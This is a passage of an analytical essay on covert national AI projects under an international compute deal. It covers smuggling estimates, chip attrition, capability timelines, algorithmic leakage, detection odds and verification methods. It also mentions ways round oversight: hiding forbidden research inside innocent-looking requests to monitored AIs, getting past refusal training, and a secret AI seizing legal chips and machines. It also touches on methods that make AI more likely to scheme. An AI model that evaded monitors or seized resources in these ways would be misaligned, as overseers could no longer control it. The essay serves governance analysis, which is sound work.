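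Much of that gap has innocent explanations. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and his co-authors therefore look at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many of them contain AI chips. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, counting only what is visible in public statistics.

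### The smuggling estimates as a test

Chip smuggling is the nearest thing to a real-world test of Plan A's estimate. Epoch AI's April 2026 study measured it in two ways. One method starts with court cases and news reports from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving the legal supply chain. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted about 141,000 H100e, and another 111,000 were missing from Megaspeed. Together, these two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. If Nvidia really did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the documented total falls to about 170,000. Epoch AI allowed for that possibility in its simulations.

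The researchers then had to guess how much smuggling went undetected. They assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of all smuggling, with a 90% range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any of the court cases does. If, for illustration, 130,000 of the documented H100e reached China, the total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25%, and 1.3 million at 10%. Epoch AI's own estimate from this method was 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

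The other method counts sellers inside China. Reporters had found dozens of vendors offering banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor. This gave 700,000 H100e. Combining the two results gave a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, the range mentioned earlier. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

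Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method for counting vendors. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which also fits Epoch AI's count of about 466,000 physical chips. Those chips are equal to more than 660,000 H100e because many are newer models that are more powerful than an H100.

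Evidence published since April suggests that the total has grown. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) report, from SemiAnalysis's tracking data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding models that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts this at up to 1.5 million chips. If the average smuggled chip were worth 1.7 H100e, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, that would be about 2.6 million H100e. This is an upper limit, because 1.5 gigawatts would run fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. SemiAnalysis sells the full data to subscribers, which makes its figure difficult to check. Grunewald also reports that, according to two people who know an executive involved, about 240,000 banned chips moved into China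 through Chinese companies, though some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought.

This evidence supports Plan A's estimate if one compares numbers of chips, but the estimate looks optimistic if one compares shares of the world's compute. The Plan A median of 1.5 million H100e is close to the top of Epoch AI's interval, so it already allows for diversion on a very large scale. However, smugglers brought an estimated 3% of the world's compute into China, which is six times Plan A's median share and twice the top of Plan A's interval. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, was about 1.3% of the world stock.

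The growth of the world stock explains most of this difference. All 660,000 H100e smuggled in by the end of 2025 would be only 0.2% of a 300-million stock, even if every chip still worked. To keep its 3%, China would need 9 million smuggled H100e by the time of the deal. The percentage in Plan A therefore implies that diversion grows much more slowly than the world's supply of chips.

### Why a deal would change the numbers

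Chips smuggled into China evade American export controls, but their owners can use them fairly openly because selling export-controlled chips is legal there. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China (Moonshot disputes the filings). Under a deal with joint inspection, China would have to declare chips like these or risk inspectors finding them in a commercial data centre. They would become diverted compute only if the government took them out of ordinary use and did not declare them.

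Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The rented chips are important for Chinese AI companies today, but they would probably add little to a covert project because they sit in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres that both sides could inspect.

Inspection would remove some of the conditions that make smuggling easy now. American investigators currently have to work from outside China, but under Plan A they would see Chinese factory and sales records and visit data centres. Smuggling routes may also narrow well before any deal. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

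A government would have advantages that smugglers lack, though. Reporters were able to count smugglers because smugglers have to find customers. A government collecting chips for its own use doesn't need to advertise, so Epoch AI's method of counting vendors would miss it. A detection rate based on tax evasion and corporate fraud is also a poor guide to how often people discover a secret state programme. And a government wouldn't have to smuggle all its chips, because it could keep back some that its own companies had bought legally or its own factories had made. Smuggling estimates don't include these chips.

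The assumption of a one-year head start could also easily be wrong. Talks on a deal as large as Plan A might take longer than a year, and a government that expected them to succeed would have a reason to begin early. Plan A's interval also assumes American competence, so it excludes clumsy inspection. The Megaspeed audit gives some idea of what inspection is like now. Inspectors under a deal would have far more authority than Nvidia's auditors did, but a range that allowed for ordinary bureaucratic failure would surely extend above 1.4%.

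### Chip failure and replacement

The size of the stock at the start isn't the whole story, because chips wear out. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic said that AI chips probably mostly break after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project badly if it couldn't obtain new ones. If a fraction $f$ of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after $t$ years is

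$$N(t) = N_0\,(1-f)^t$$

where $N_0$ is the starting number. With 500,000 chips and a failure rate of 10% a year, about 114,000 are left after 14 years. The result depends a lot on the failure rate:

| Yearly failure rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 387,000 | 299,000 | 244,000 |
| 10% | 295,000 | 174,000 | 114,000 |
| 20% | 164,000 | 54,000 | 22,000 |

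The critic's remark implies a rate between the last two rows. If exactly half the chips broke within five years, the yearly rate would be about 13%, and about 72,000 chips would be left after 14 years. A constant rate is a simplification, since hardware tends to fail more often when it is very new or very old. But at roughly these rates, a covert project that takes more than a decade would have only a fraction of its original chips in its final years, unless it could replace them.

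If 10% of its chips fail each year, a covert project needs 50,000 H100e a year to keep 500,000 running. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought almost ten times that many, about 480,000, into China in 2025. Plan A's controls on factory sales ought to make smuggling on that scale impossible, but the project would need only a tiny share of legal production. If the world stock doubles from 300 million H100e in a year, 50,000 is 1/6,000 of the amount added. Chips also keep getting more powerful. If a new chip is worth ten H100e, the project needs only 5,000 of them a year.

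China could also make replacements itself. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire supply for 2028, it would reach only about 11%. But a covert project needs much less computing power than a company trying to compete with Nvidia. Suppose that Nvidia makes 50 million H100e in 2028, about half of the 100 million needed to double the world stock to 200 million that year. One percent of Nvidia's output would then be 500,000 H100e, or ten years of replacements.

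So Chinese factories could probably make enough chips, and the critic's objection depends on how good the audits are. Nearly perfect audits would shrink the covert stock roughly as in the table, but if a few chips in every ten thousand go missing, it may not shrink at all. Location verification, meaning methods for checking where a chip is, might help. Tavenner reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in using it to detect smuggling.

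Auditing also gets harder as the legal stock grows, which it does very quickly under Plan A. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, inspectors must account for 99.83% of all AI compute when the world has 300 million H100e, and 99.98% when it has 3 billion.

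## The capability path of a covert project

To simulate a covert project, modellers keep the equations they use for a leading company and change the inputs. They replace the company's growing supply of chips with a hidden stock that stays the same size or shrinks, and that has to cover training, experiments and AI coders. In each simulated year, the project improves its software by doing its own research and by copying some of what the legal projects have discovered. The modellers then work out how capable an AI the project could train, and repeat the process until the project reaches TED-AI and superintelligence. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A co-author described the tools as a model of AI progress combined with a model of "black sites", or hidden data centres.

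The danger from a covert project depends heavily on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before companies would have built an Automated Coder, an AI that does all the coding. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one author writes that things look very good with this timing and even better with an earlier start, but that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins once the Automated Coder exists. This is probably because a government could then hide copies of it, so its secret project wouldn't have to develop one.

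### The covert branch

In the scenario's covert branch, China's secret project starts around 2030 with 500,000 H100e. A reader concluded from the branch that the project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. One author replied, explaining why the project is so slow, and did not dispute the dates. They also fit Alexander's figure of over a decade.

In Plan D, where everybody races, superintelligence arrives in 2031 by the reader's interpretation and in 2030 according to AI Futures Project's announcement, so the deal interrupts the work with only about a year left. The reader was baffled that a government would need more than ten years to finish it, especially when companies are publishing virtually all of their algorithms. The reader also thought the project should start close to the finish, because AI just short of TED-AI would by then be ordinary technology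 all over the world.

In reply, the author mainly cited the 200-fold difference in chips. The covert project has 500,000, while legal AI research has roughly 100 million. Kokotajlo made the same argument in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, saying that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of compute. The author added that some algorithms do leak to the covert project, and that Plan A tries to minimise this.

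The discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* contains a separate answer to the reader's point about a head start. Another reader there doubted that the world could have millions of expert-level AIs for years without anybody producing superintelligence. The Plan A team replied that a secret project would find it very hard to use the legal AIs for its research, because the legal data centres monitor what people do with them. A Chinese official could use an expert-level AI for ordinary work every day, but could not set ten thousand copies to work on new training methods without somebody noticing.

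It isn't clear how well this monitoring would work. A commenter on the announcement noted that Plan A's protection against misuse depends partly on training AIs to refuse dangerous requests, and that people reliably find ways around such training. The same commenter noted that the plan's own transparency supplement says in a footnote that a cheater might hide research inside innocent-looking requests. If this worked at scale, the covert project would have far more research labour than its own chips could supply. It would still have to run its experiments on those chips, and in the AI Futures Model, extra labour only partly makes up for missing chips.

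### One year's work with a two-hundredth of the chips

A 200-fold shortage of chips does not make research 200 times slower, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The following calculation is a simplification and not the Plan A team's method. Suppose that research speed scales as compute to the power $a$. The time the covert project needs for one year of the legal projects' work is then

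$$\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000}\right)^{a} \text{ years} = 200^{a} \text{ years}$$

With $a = 0.5$, this is about 14 years, so a project that starts in 2030 would finish in 2044, as in the covert branch.

The close match is partly luck, because 0.5 is a reasonable value but only a round number. With the parameter values from the simulated year, the AI Futures Model's equation for experiments gives about 11 years if the covert project has as much coding labour as the legal projects.

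A more serious problem is that the calculation compares the covert project with a rival that holds all 100 million research chips, which no single company would hold in a race. The Plan A team says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If each leading laboratory had 30 times as much, then by the same formula one year's work would take the covert project about five and a half years, and it would finish in the mid-2030s.

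The amount of work left is also uncertain. The deal begins in 2029 and the race would have ended in 2030 or 2031, so one to two years of work might remain when the deal begins. The table shows how much this matters, still with $a = 0.5$.

| Rival | Shortage of chips | Time for one year's work | Time for two years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legal AI research in 2029 | 200-fold | 14 years | 28 years |
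| One leading laboratory before the deal | 30-fold | 5.5 years | 11 years |

If the rival is one laboratory and only a year's work is left, the delay is about half the ten-plus years that seem almost inevitable from the 200-fold ratio. For the scenario's dates to hold, something else would also have to slow the project.

A covert project with a thirtieth of the racing laboratory's training compute needs software 30 times as efficient to produce the same AI. It has to make the same discoveries more slowly, and also make others that the laboratory never needed. Training for longer helps somewhat, since a two-year run uses eight times as much compute as a three-month run on the same chips. But the racing laboratory would have been adding chips all year, while the covert project's chips wear out and may be hard to replace.

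The feedback from AI doing research does not automatically make up for a covert project's slowness. If the project worked at a fixed fraction of the racing laboratory's speed at every level of capability, its whole path, including its acceleration, would stretch by the same factor. For example, if the laboratory doubled its speed every six months, a covert project working at one-fourteenth of the laboratory's speed at each level of capability would double its own speed every seven years.

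The branch's rough dates suggest, though, that the covert project's handicap is largest early on and shrinks later. The project takes 13 years to reach TED-AI and then only one more to reach superintelligence. If it took 14 times as long as a racing laboratory at every stage, the racing laboratory would have to go from TED-AI to superintelligence in less than four weeks.

There are plausible reasons for this. With few chips in the early years, the project trains weaker AI and runs fewer copies of it, so it automates less of its research and falls further behind. By the 2040s it can draw on more than a decade of other people's algorithms, which let it do more with each chip. Once it has a TED-AI, it has researchers as good as the best humans, who can choose experiments carefully and waste fewer chips. If the branch is right about this, a covert project could look harmless for most of its existence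 and then become dangerous within about a year.

### How much of the legal projects' progress leaks

Algorithmic leakage depends on what the deal requires companies to reveal. The Plan A team considered three sets of rules:

- Total research transparency is the version that Plan A adopts. Companies publish almost all their training code and algorithms. To a first approximation, Planned Obsolescence explains, anybody could see whatever an AI company's researchers see and run any experiment that they can run. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, stay secret even from the researchers, and so does customer data.
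- Under filtered transparency, a select group of auditors and researchers sees the code but works in long-term isolation. They send out redacted reports containing only the safety information that both governments have agreed to release.
- Under algorithmic security, the isolated group can send out almost nothing. The outside world gets an occasional one-bit signal, which is enough for "safe" or "not safe" and no more.

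One of Plan A's authors has published estimates for each. The estimates for the leakage of algorithms and data come from the transparency supplement, and the others are the author's own.

| Rules | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress usable by a covert project | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
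| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of the legal projects' progress comes from better algorithms and data and the other half from more training compute. Nobody can copy a data centre, but the benefit of a training run ends up in the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets that benefit without owning the chips. For total research transparency the sum is

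$$0.5 \times 67\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 38.5\%$$

which the author gives as 38%. The same method gives 24% for filtered transparency and 7% for algorithmic security.

The original table's heading is confusing because it describes the 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares of algorithmic progress *defended*, but the totals work only if these are the shares that leak. Taken literally, the heading would mean that total research transparency leaks about 22% of all progress and algorithmic security leaks 43%, so publishing research would leak less than securing it.

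In the scenario, only 67% of the algorithms leak when companies publish nearly everything, though elsewhere the same author writes that one can assume algorithms would leak entirely. A footnote in the scenario suggests that the figure may be lower because some advances are hard to pass on. Companies build huge libraries of practice tasks for training AI by trial and error, design software to fit particular chips, and use some methods that depend on having a great deal of compute. A covert project might read about all of these and still be unable to use them.

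One commenter thinks the dependence on scale is much stronger, with about 90% of algorithmic progress depending on it. If a covert project could use none of that progress, the leakage of algorithms would fall from 67% to at most 10%, and the total would fall from 38% to about 10%. However, the commenter gave no evidence for the 90% figure, and a method that works best at a very large scale may still be of some use to a smaller project. Plan A's covert project also isn't tiny, since 500,000 H100e was about 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

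The 10% for weights may be more realistic as a one-in-ten chance of stealing the latest model than as a tenth of the model, because a government that steals an AI model usually gets all of it. A covert project could then use about 34% of the legal projects' progress nine times out of ten, and about 84% the other time. The average is still 38%, but most of the danger comes from the case where the theft succeeds.

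Plan A's physical security is meant to make that theft very difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten, the legal data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving for USB drives. A commenter asked about another route, distillation, which means training a new AI on an existing one's answers. It requires enough access to ask a great many questions, but not the weights.

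A covert project with 38% leakage does not necessarily advance at 38% of the legal projects' speed, because it adds its own discoveries to the ones it copies, and the amount it can copy changes over time. New methods arrive steadily while the legal ceiling is rising. During the pause, the supply should shrink, but it won't stop. One author thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving algorithms as a side effect, and the Plan A model allows for some progress of this kind.

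Copying also can't take a covert project past the legal projects. To overtake them, it needs its own discoveries or methods that the legal projects have given up. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would prevent a secret project from recreating forbidden algorithms, and this seems to be a weakness. For example, regulators might require AI systems to reason in readable English, even if a less readable method would be more efficient. The legal companies would make up for the lost efficiency with extra chips. A covert project could use the more efficient method, and its shortage of chips would give it a strong reason to do so.

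### Why Plan A prefers chips to algorithms

Plan A's regulators try to make most of the improvement in AI come from compute because, as one of the authors put it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The leakage sum shows how much this could help. If a quarter of the legal projects' progress came from algorithms and three quarters from compute, the share usable by a covert project would be

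$$0.25 \times 67\% + 0.75 \times 10\% \approx 24\%$$

That share is as low as under filtered transparency, even though companies would still be publishing everything. If three quarters of the progress came from algorithms instead, the share would be about 53%. The 50–50 split in the author's table is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for a plan that aims to get most of its progress from compute.

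Slowing algorithmic progress also matters because better algorithms can make up for having few chips. One commenter estimated that software and hardware each normally improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, ten years of software progress would roughly offset the covert project's 200-fold shortage of chips. Algorithms improve much faster in the simulated year, by a factor of five. If legal companies kept improving algorithms at anything like these rates and published the results, a shortage of chips would stop being much of an obstacle to training a dangerous AI.

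More compute also helps Plan A by letting companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as readable reasoning. It is easier to reverse than algorithmic progress, because governments can destroy data centres if the deal fails but can't make people forget an algorithm. However, any chips they don't destroy would speed up a renewed race.

It is unclear whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress at all. Publishing all research should help, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy immediately. But researchers like to publish, and well-funded companies that let them might attract better researchers and make faster progress. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, found this argument compelling when an interviewer raised it. He said the most important part of the slowdown has to come from regulation and not from transparency alone.

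A sceptical commenter described how such regulation might go wrong. In this story, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. The AI also seems slightly cleverer, though standard tests don't show this. By the time the American regulator has discussed the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the method makes AI more likely to scheme, but getting it withdrawn would now require threats to other countries from the president, who is occupied with other matters. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way, and was much more confident that they could control chips and factories.

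Another commenter, from Lightcone, proposed a plan based on that confidence. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve as fast as the remaining chips allowed, which the commenter thought might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. This would be easier to enforce, and a smaller legal stock would be easier to audit. But nearly all legal progress would then come from algorithms, so by the same calculation as before, the share a covert project could use would rise towards 67%. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would also be a larger fraction of the world's compute. Whether the covert project would be better off depends on how much the chip restrictions slowed the legal research it was copying.

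Other proposals would restrict AI research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. One commenter on Plan A went further and wanted penalties for sharing new methods, which only researchers with security clearances could access. The United States and China would also keep officials in each other's laboratories at all times.

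Secrecy of this kind would keep ideas from the public, but another commenter replied that the American and Chinese governments are the most likely to run large covert projects, and that both would know about any breakthrough under these rules. Either could then use it in secret. This is a good objection, and it explains why filtered transparency and algorithmic security isolate auditors for long periods, since auditors who could go home could take the algorithms with them. But according to the table, isolation also means that the public loses most or all of the safety information it would get under total research transparency. One of Plan A's authors thinks that keeping this information open might be worth several years of slowdown, because regulators would make much better decisions.

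A complete halt to legal research, as under Plan S, would leave a covert project with nothing new to copy. In one author's thought experiment about Plan S, a covert project with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, an improvement of about 26% to 58% a year. In 2040 it is still a few years away from automating AI research, and superintelligence probably takes a few years more. Although this is not the output of a model, it suggests that having a fifth of the chips and no leaks might delay superintelligence by only a few years compared with Plan A's covert branch. The legal projects would also have made no progress since the halt, so the covert project would overtake them as soon as it made any real progress of its own.

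## Detection and response

A covert project that needs 14 years to reach superintelligence also has to stay secret for 14 years. Plan A's median estimate of the hidden stock leaves out the chance of later discovery. To include it, a modeller can use a yearly detection rate $d$, the probability that the other side finds the project in a given year if it hasn't already done so. The chance that the project is still hidden after $t$ years is

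$$H(t) = (1-d)^t$$

If the chance of detection is 10% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance of staying hidden for 14 years is $0.9^{14}$, or about 23%. The table also shows two shorter projects, with durations taken from simulations in which the covert project's rival was a single laboratory.

| Yearly detection rate | Still hidden after 5.5 years | After 11 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
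| 5% | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| 10% | 56% | 31% | 23% |
| 20% | 29% | 9% | 4% |

If a covert project has a 10% chance of being detected each year, one that needs five and a half years will probably finish before anybody finds it, while one that needs 14 years probably won't.

Nobody knows the true detection rate, and that makes long-lived secrets more likely than the table suggests. Suppose a project is equally likely to be well hidden, with a 2% chance of detection each year, or badly hidden, with an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of lasting 14 years rises from 23% to 41%, because three quarters of the well-hidden projects survive. A project that has lasted that long is very probably well hidden, so the chance of finding it in the following year is only about 3%.

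The detection rate would also change over time, and would probably be highest at the start, while the project's builders are moving chips and fitting out a site. Plan A's estimate of diverted chips already assumes that the Americans get no unambiguous evidence during that period, so a modeller who adds a high detection rate for the same months would count the risk of detection twice.

### Weak clues and false alarms

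Intelligence agencies rarely find a whole project at once. They collect clues, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each clue should change their belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{project}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{no project}\mid\text{clue})} = \frac{P(\text{project})}{P(\text{no project})} \times \frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{project})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{no project})}$$

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China has a covert project, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then notice unexplained power use at a military site, which they judge three times as likely if a project exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 50%, and five in total would raise it above 95%. The clues need to be independent because five reports from one informant are worth little more than one.

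Finding no covert project is also evidence that none exists, though weaker than one might hope. If analysts start with a 10% probability that a project exists, and an existing project has a 10% chance of being detected each year, ten years without a discovery lower their estimate only to about 4%.

False alarms make clues harder to act on. If a government hides chips at 2 of its 1,000 large industrial sites, a screening method that flags 90% of the sites with hidden chips and 2% of the others would give about two correct alarms and twenty false ones. Each flagged site would have only an 8% chance of containing hidden chips. This is a minor problem if inspectors are allowed to visit all 22 sites. Otherwise, another government has to make an accusation that is probably wrong, and each mistaken accusation makes the next one easier to dismiss.

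The evidence a government needs depends on how it wants to respond. A 25% chance that a building houses a covert AI project might justify a request to visit, but hardly a bombing.

### Ways of finding a project

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that verification is feasible with enough political will, but that the vast majority of methods still need years of research. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on 18 expert interviews and describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Three use equipment on or near the chips, and a state could probably get around these until researchers have developed and tested them further. The other three rely on people and need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would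 work.

The table combines the two studies' judgements.

| Method | Readiness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Could begin at once | Depends on access and on stopping smuggling |
| Chips report their own location | Needs new chips or an added processor | Weak until chips resist tampering better |
| Devices check the data passing between chips | Needs research and engineering | Potentially strong, and could work with existing chips |
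| Sensors measure a data centre's power use | Needs research and engineering | Potentially strong when combined with checks on declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Disputed |
| Interviews with staff | Mostly ready | Depends on whether staff can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Unclear, and hard for third parties to check |
| Satellite images | Already in use | A supplement to the other methods |

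Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to spot, and advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites work together as one. But inspectors can only track chips they have already found. Sensors and data taps have the same limitation because someone has to install them. Inspectors can use them to stop a government from using its declared chips for forbidden work, but not to find undeclared chips.

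According to a commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, Plan A aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute, but it has no comparable figure for how often a cheater could get forbidden research on declared chips past the monitored AIs. The commenter thought researchers could measure this rate. The commenter also doubted that treaties could keep up with the technology, because nuclear arms control took about twenty years to reach real verification and AI changes within months.

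Hidden chips still use electricity. The figures for smuggled chips imply roughly a kilowatt each, so 500,000 H100s would need about half a gigawatt, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips would need considerably less for the same computing power. Power use by itself is usually a weak clue, because plenty of ordinary industry uses as much as a data centre. Satellites can show large buildings and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images, as one tool among several, to provide an independent check because companies' own publications are not enough.

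Covert projects can also be exposed by people who know about them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheater has and how loyal they are. For example, if each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that someone exposes it that year is about 9.5% with 500 such people and 1% with 50.

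The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, but the relationship gives reason to doubt that the detection rate will rise over time. A covert project that automates its own research needs fewer human researchers, so it could become harder to expose just as it becomes more dangerous. As a possible remedy, Scher and Thiergart discuss training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for present AI after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for more capable systems. A covert project that trains its own AI would also have no reason to train it to refuse.

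*Espionage in Our AI Future*, which the CIA published in March 2026, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also produce a great deal of disinformation and noise. Clues would become more common, but each would be weaker evidence. The paper concludes that human sources will therefore matter more, though it notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

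### How long past programmes stayed secret

Governments have hidden weapons programmes for very different lengths of time. The table lists five well-known cases, with approximate years because the start of a secret programme is often unclear.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years | Main source of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (to the Soviet Union) | 1942 | 1942 | Under 1 | Spies |
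| Syrian reactor at al-Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile opposition group |

Counting the Manhattan Project as one year, the five programmes stayed secret for a combined 49 years, so the average detection rate was about 10% a year. This gives the illustrative figure only a little support. Another choice of cases would give a different rate, and the average is too high because the table cannot include programmes that nobody ever discovered. On the other hand, foreign governments often had suspicions well before the date of exposure, and American inspectors were not living alongside these programmes, as they would be under Plan A.

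International inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site regularly during the 1980s, but they checked what Iraq had declared and learned of its enrichment programme only after Iraq had lost a war. Sensors at declared data centres would similarly miss work at undeclared ones.

The Soviet programme shows how long strong clues can remain in dispute. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

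The Manhattan Project is the most encouraging precedent for detecting a covert AI project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies, motivated mostly by ideology, gave the Soviet Union information on both the plutonium bomb and uranium enrichment. American counterintelligence was split between several agencies, and the project needed talented people too badly to be selective in hiring. A covert AI project that had to recruit scarce experts might have the same trouble. But Germany had no such sources inside the project and never learned how far the Americans had got. The chance of detection can therefore differ greatly between rivals, and American access to people inside a secret Chinese project would probably be much poorer than Soviet access to Los Alamos.

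### Whether anyone would find it, and act

The Plan A team expects covert projects to be discovered. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one author wrote that by 2040 in the scenario, people are very confident that no covert project exists, because of better technology, such as lie detectors, and ways to check what AI systems are doing without revealing private information. The author thought the other side would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100 equivalents even without those tools, though the team was less sure of this.

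The covert branch reaches TED-AI only in about 2043, so discovery by 2040 would come in time. But at a detection rate of 10% a year, about a third of projects that began in 2030 would still be hidden in 2040, and the new tools would have to find most of them. One author puts the chance of good lie detectors at about two thirds if AI stops at expert level, and at about 95% with superintelligence. The same author says lie detectors are not important to whether Plan A is a good idea, which seems inconsistent with relying on them to rule out a covert project. Lie detection would also require a cheating government to let foreigners test the officials who knew about the cheating. Refusing would be suspicious, but a government might also refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting other military secrets.

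A reader of AI Futures Project's blog quoted a passage from the scenario that gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough. If the chance of staying hidden is 23%, fewer than 44% of the hidden projects can be fast enough for that estimate to hold. If every project were fast enough within 14 years, the detection rate would have to be at least 15% a year.

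One critic, who was less afraid of covert projects than the Plan A team, thought espionage had a more than 70% chance of uncovering one, which is at least 8% per year over 14 years. However, that estimate was for a world that had dismantled its chip industry, where even a successful secret AI would attract attention as soon as it started building robots and factories. The critic considered Plan A more vulnerable because the world would already be full of robots and factories, and a secret AI could try to take over a few percent of the legal chips and machines instead of building its own.

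Another critic of Plan A accepts that the plan makes cheating visible but questions whether leaders would act on the evidence. Somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and that person may have strong reasons to prefer the innocent explanation. A president who negotiated the deal, for instance, would not want to announce that it had failed. If leaders act on only half of the discoveries, an annual detection rate of 10% is effectively 5%, and the project's chance of lasting 14 years without interference rises from 23% to 49%. The chance may be higher still, because leaders who have explained away one warning are likely to explain away the next.

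Governments with much the same evidence can disagree about how much they need before they act, as Israel and the United States did over a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel showed the United States its evidence, and American intelligence agreed that the building was a reactor. But the Americans had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had not found the other facilities it would need, and President Bush declined to attack. Israel bombed the reactor that September.

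Clear rules could leave less to the judgement of worried politicians. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The accusing government would then need to show only that the other side had refused to cooperate, not what inspectors would have found.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that finds a covert project could demand an inspection, publish its evidence, impose sanctions or leave the deal. It could also attack the project. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, helped write a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any state close to dominating the others through AI threatens their survival, whether or not it can control what it builds. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage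 the project by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, destroying its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying to race ahead.

Plan A includes a narrower version of MAIM, "mutually assured compute destruction", which depends on each side keeping data centres within the other's reach. MAIM's third author complained in the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan A didn't cite the earlier proposal, and the Plan A team promised to add a footnote.

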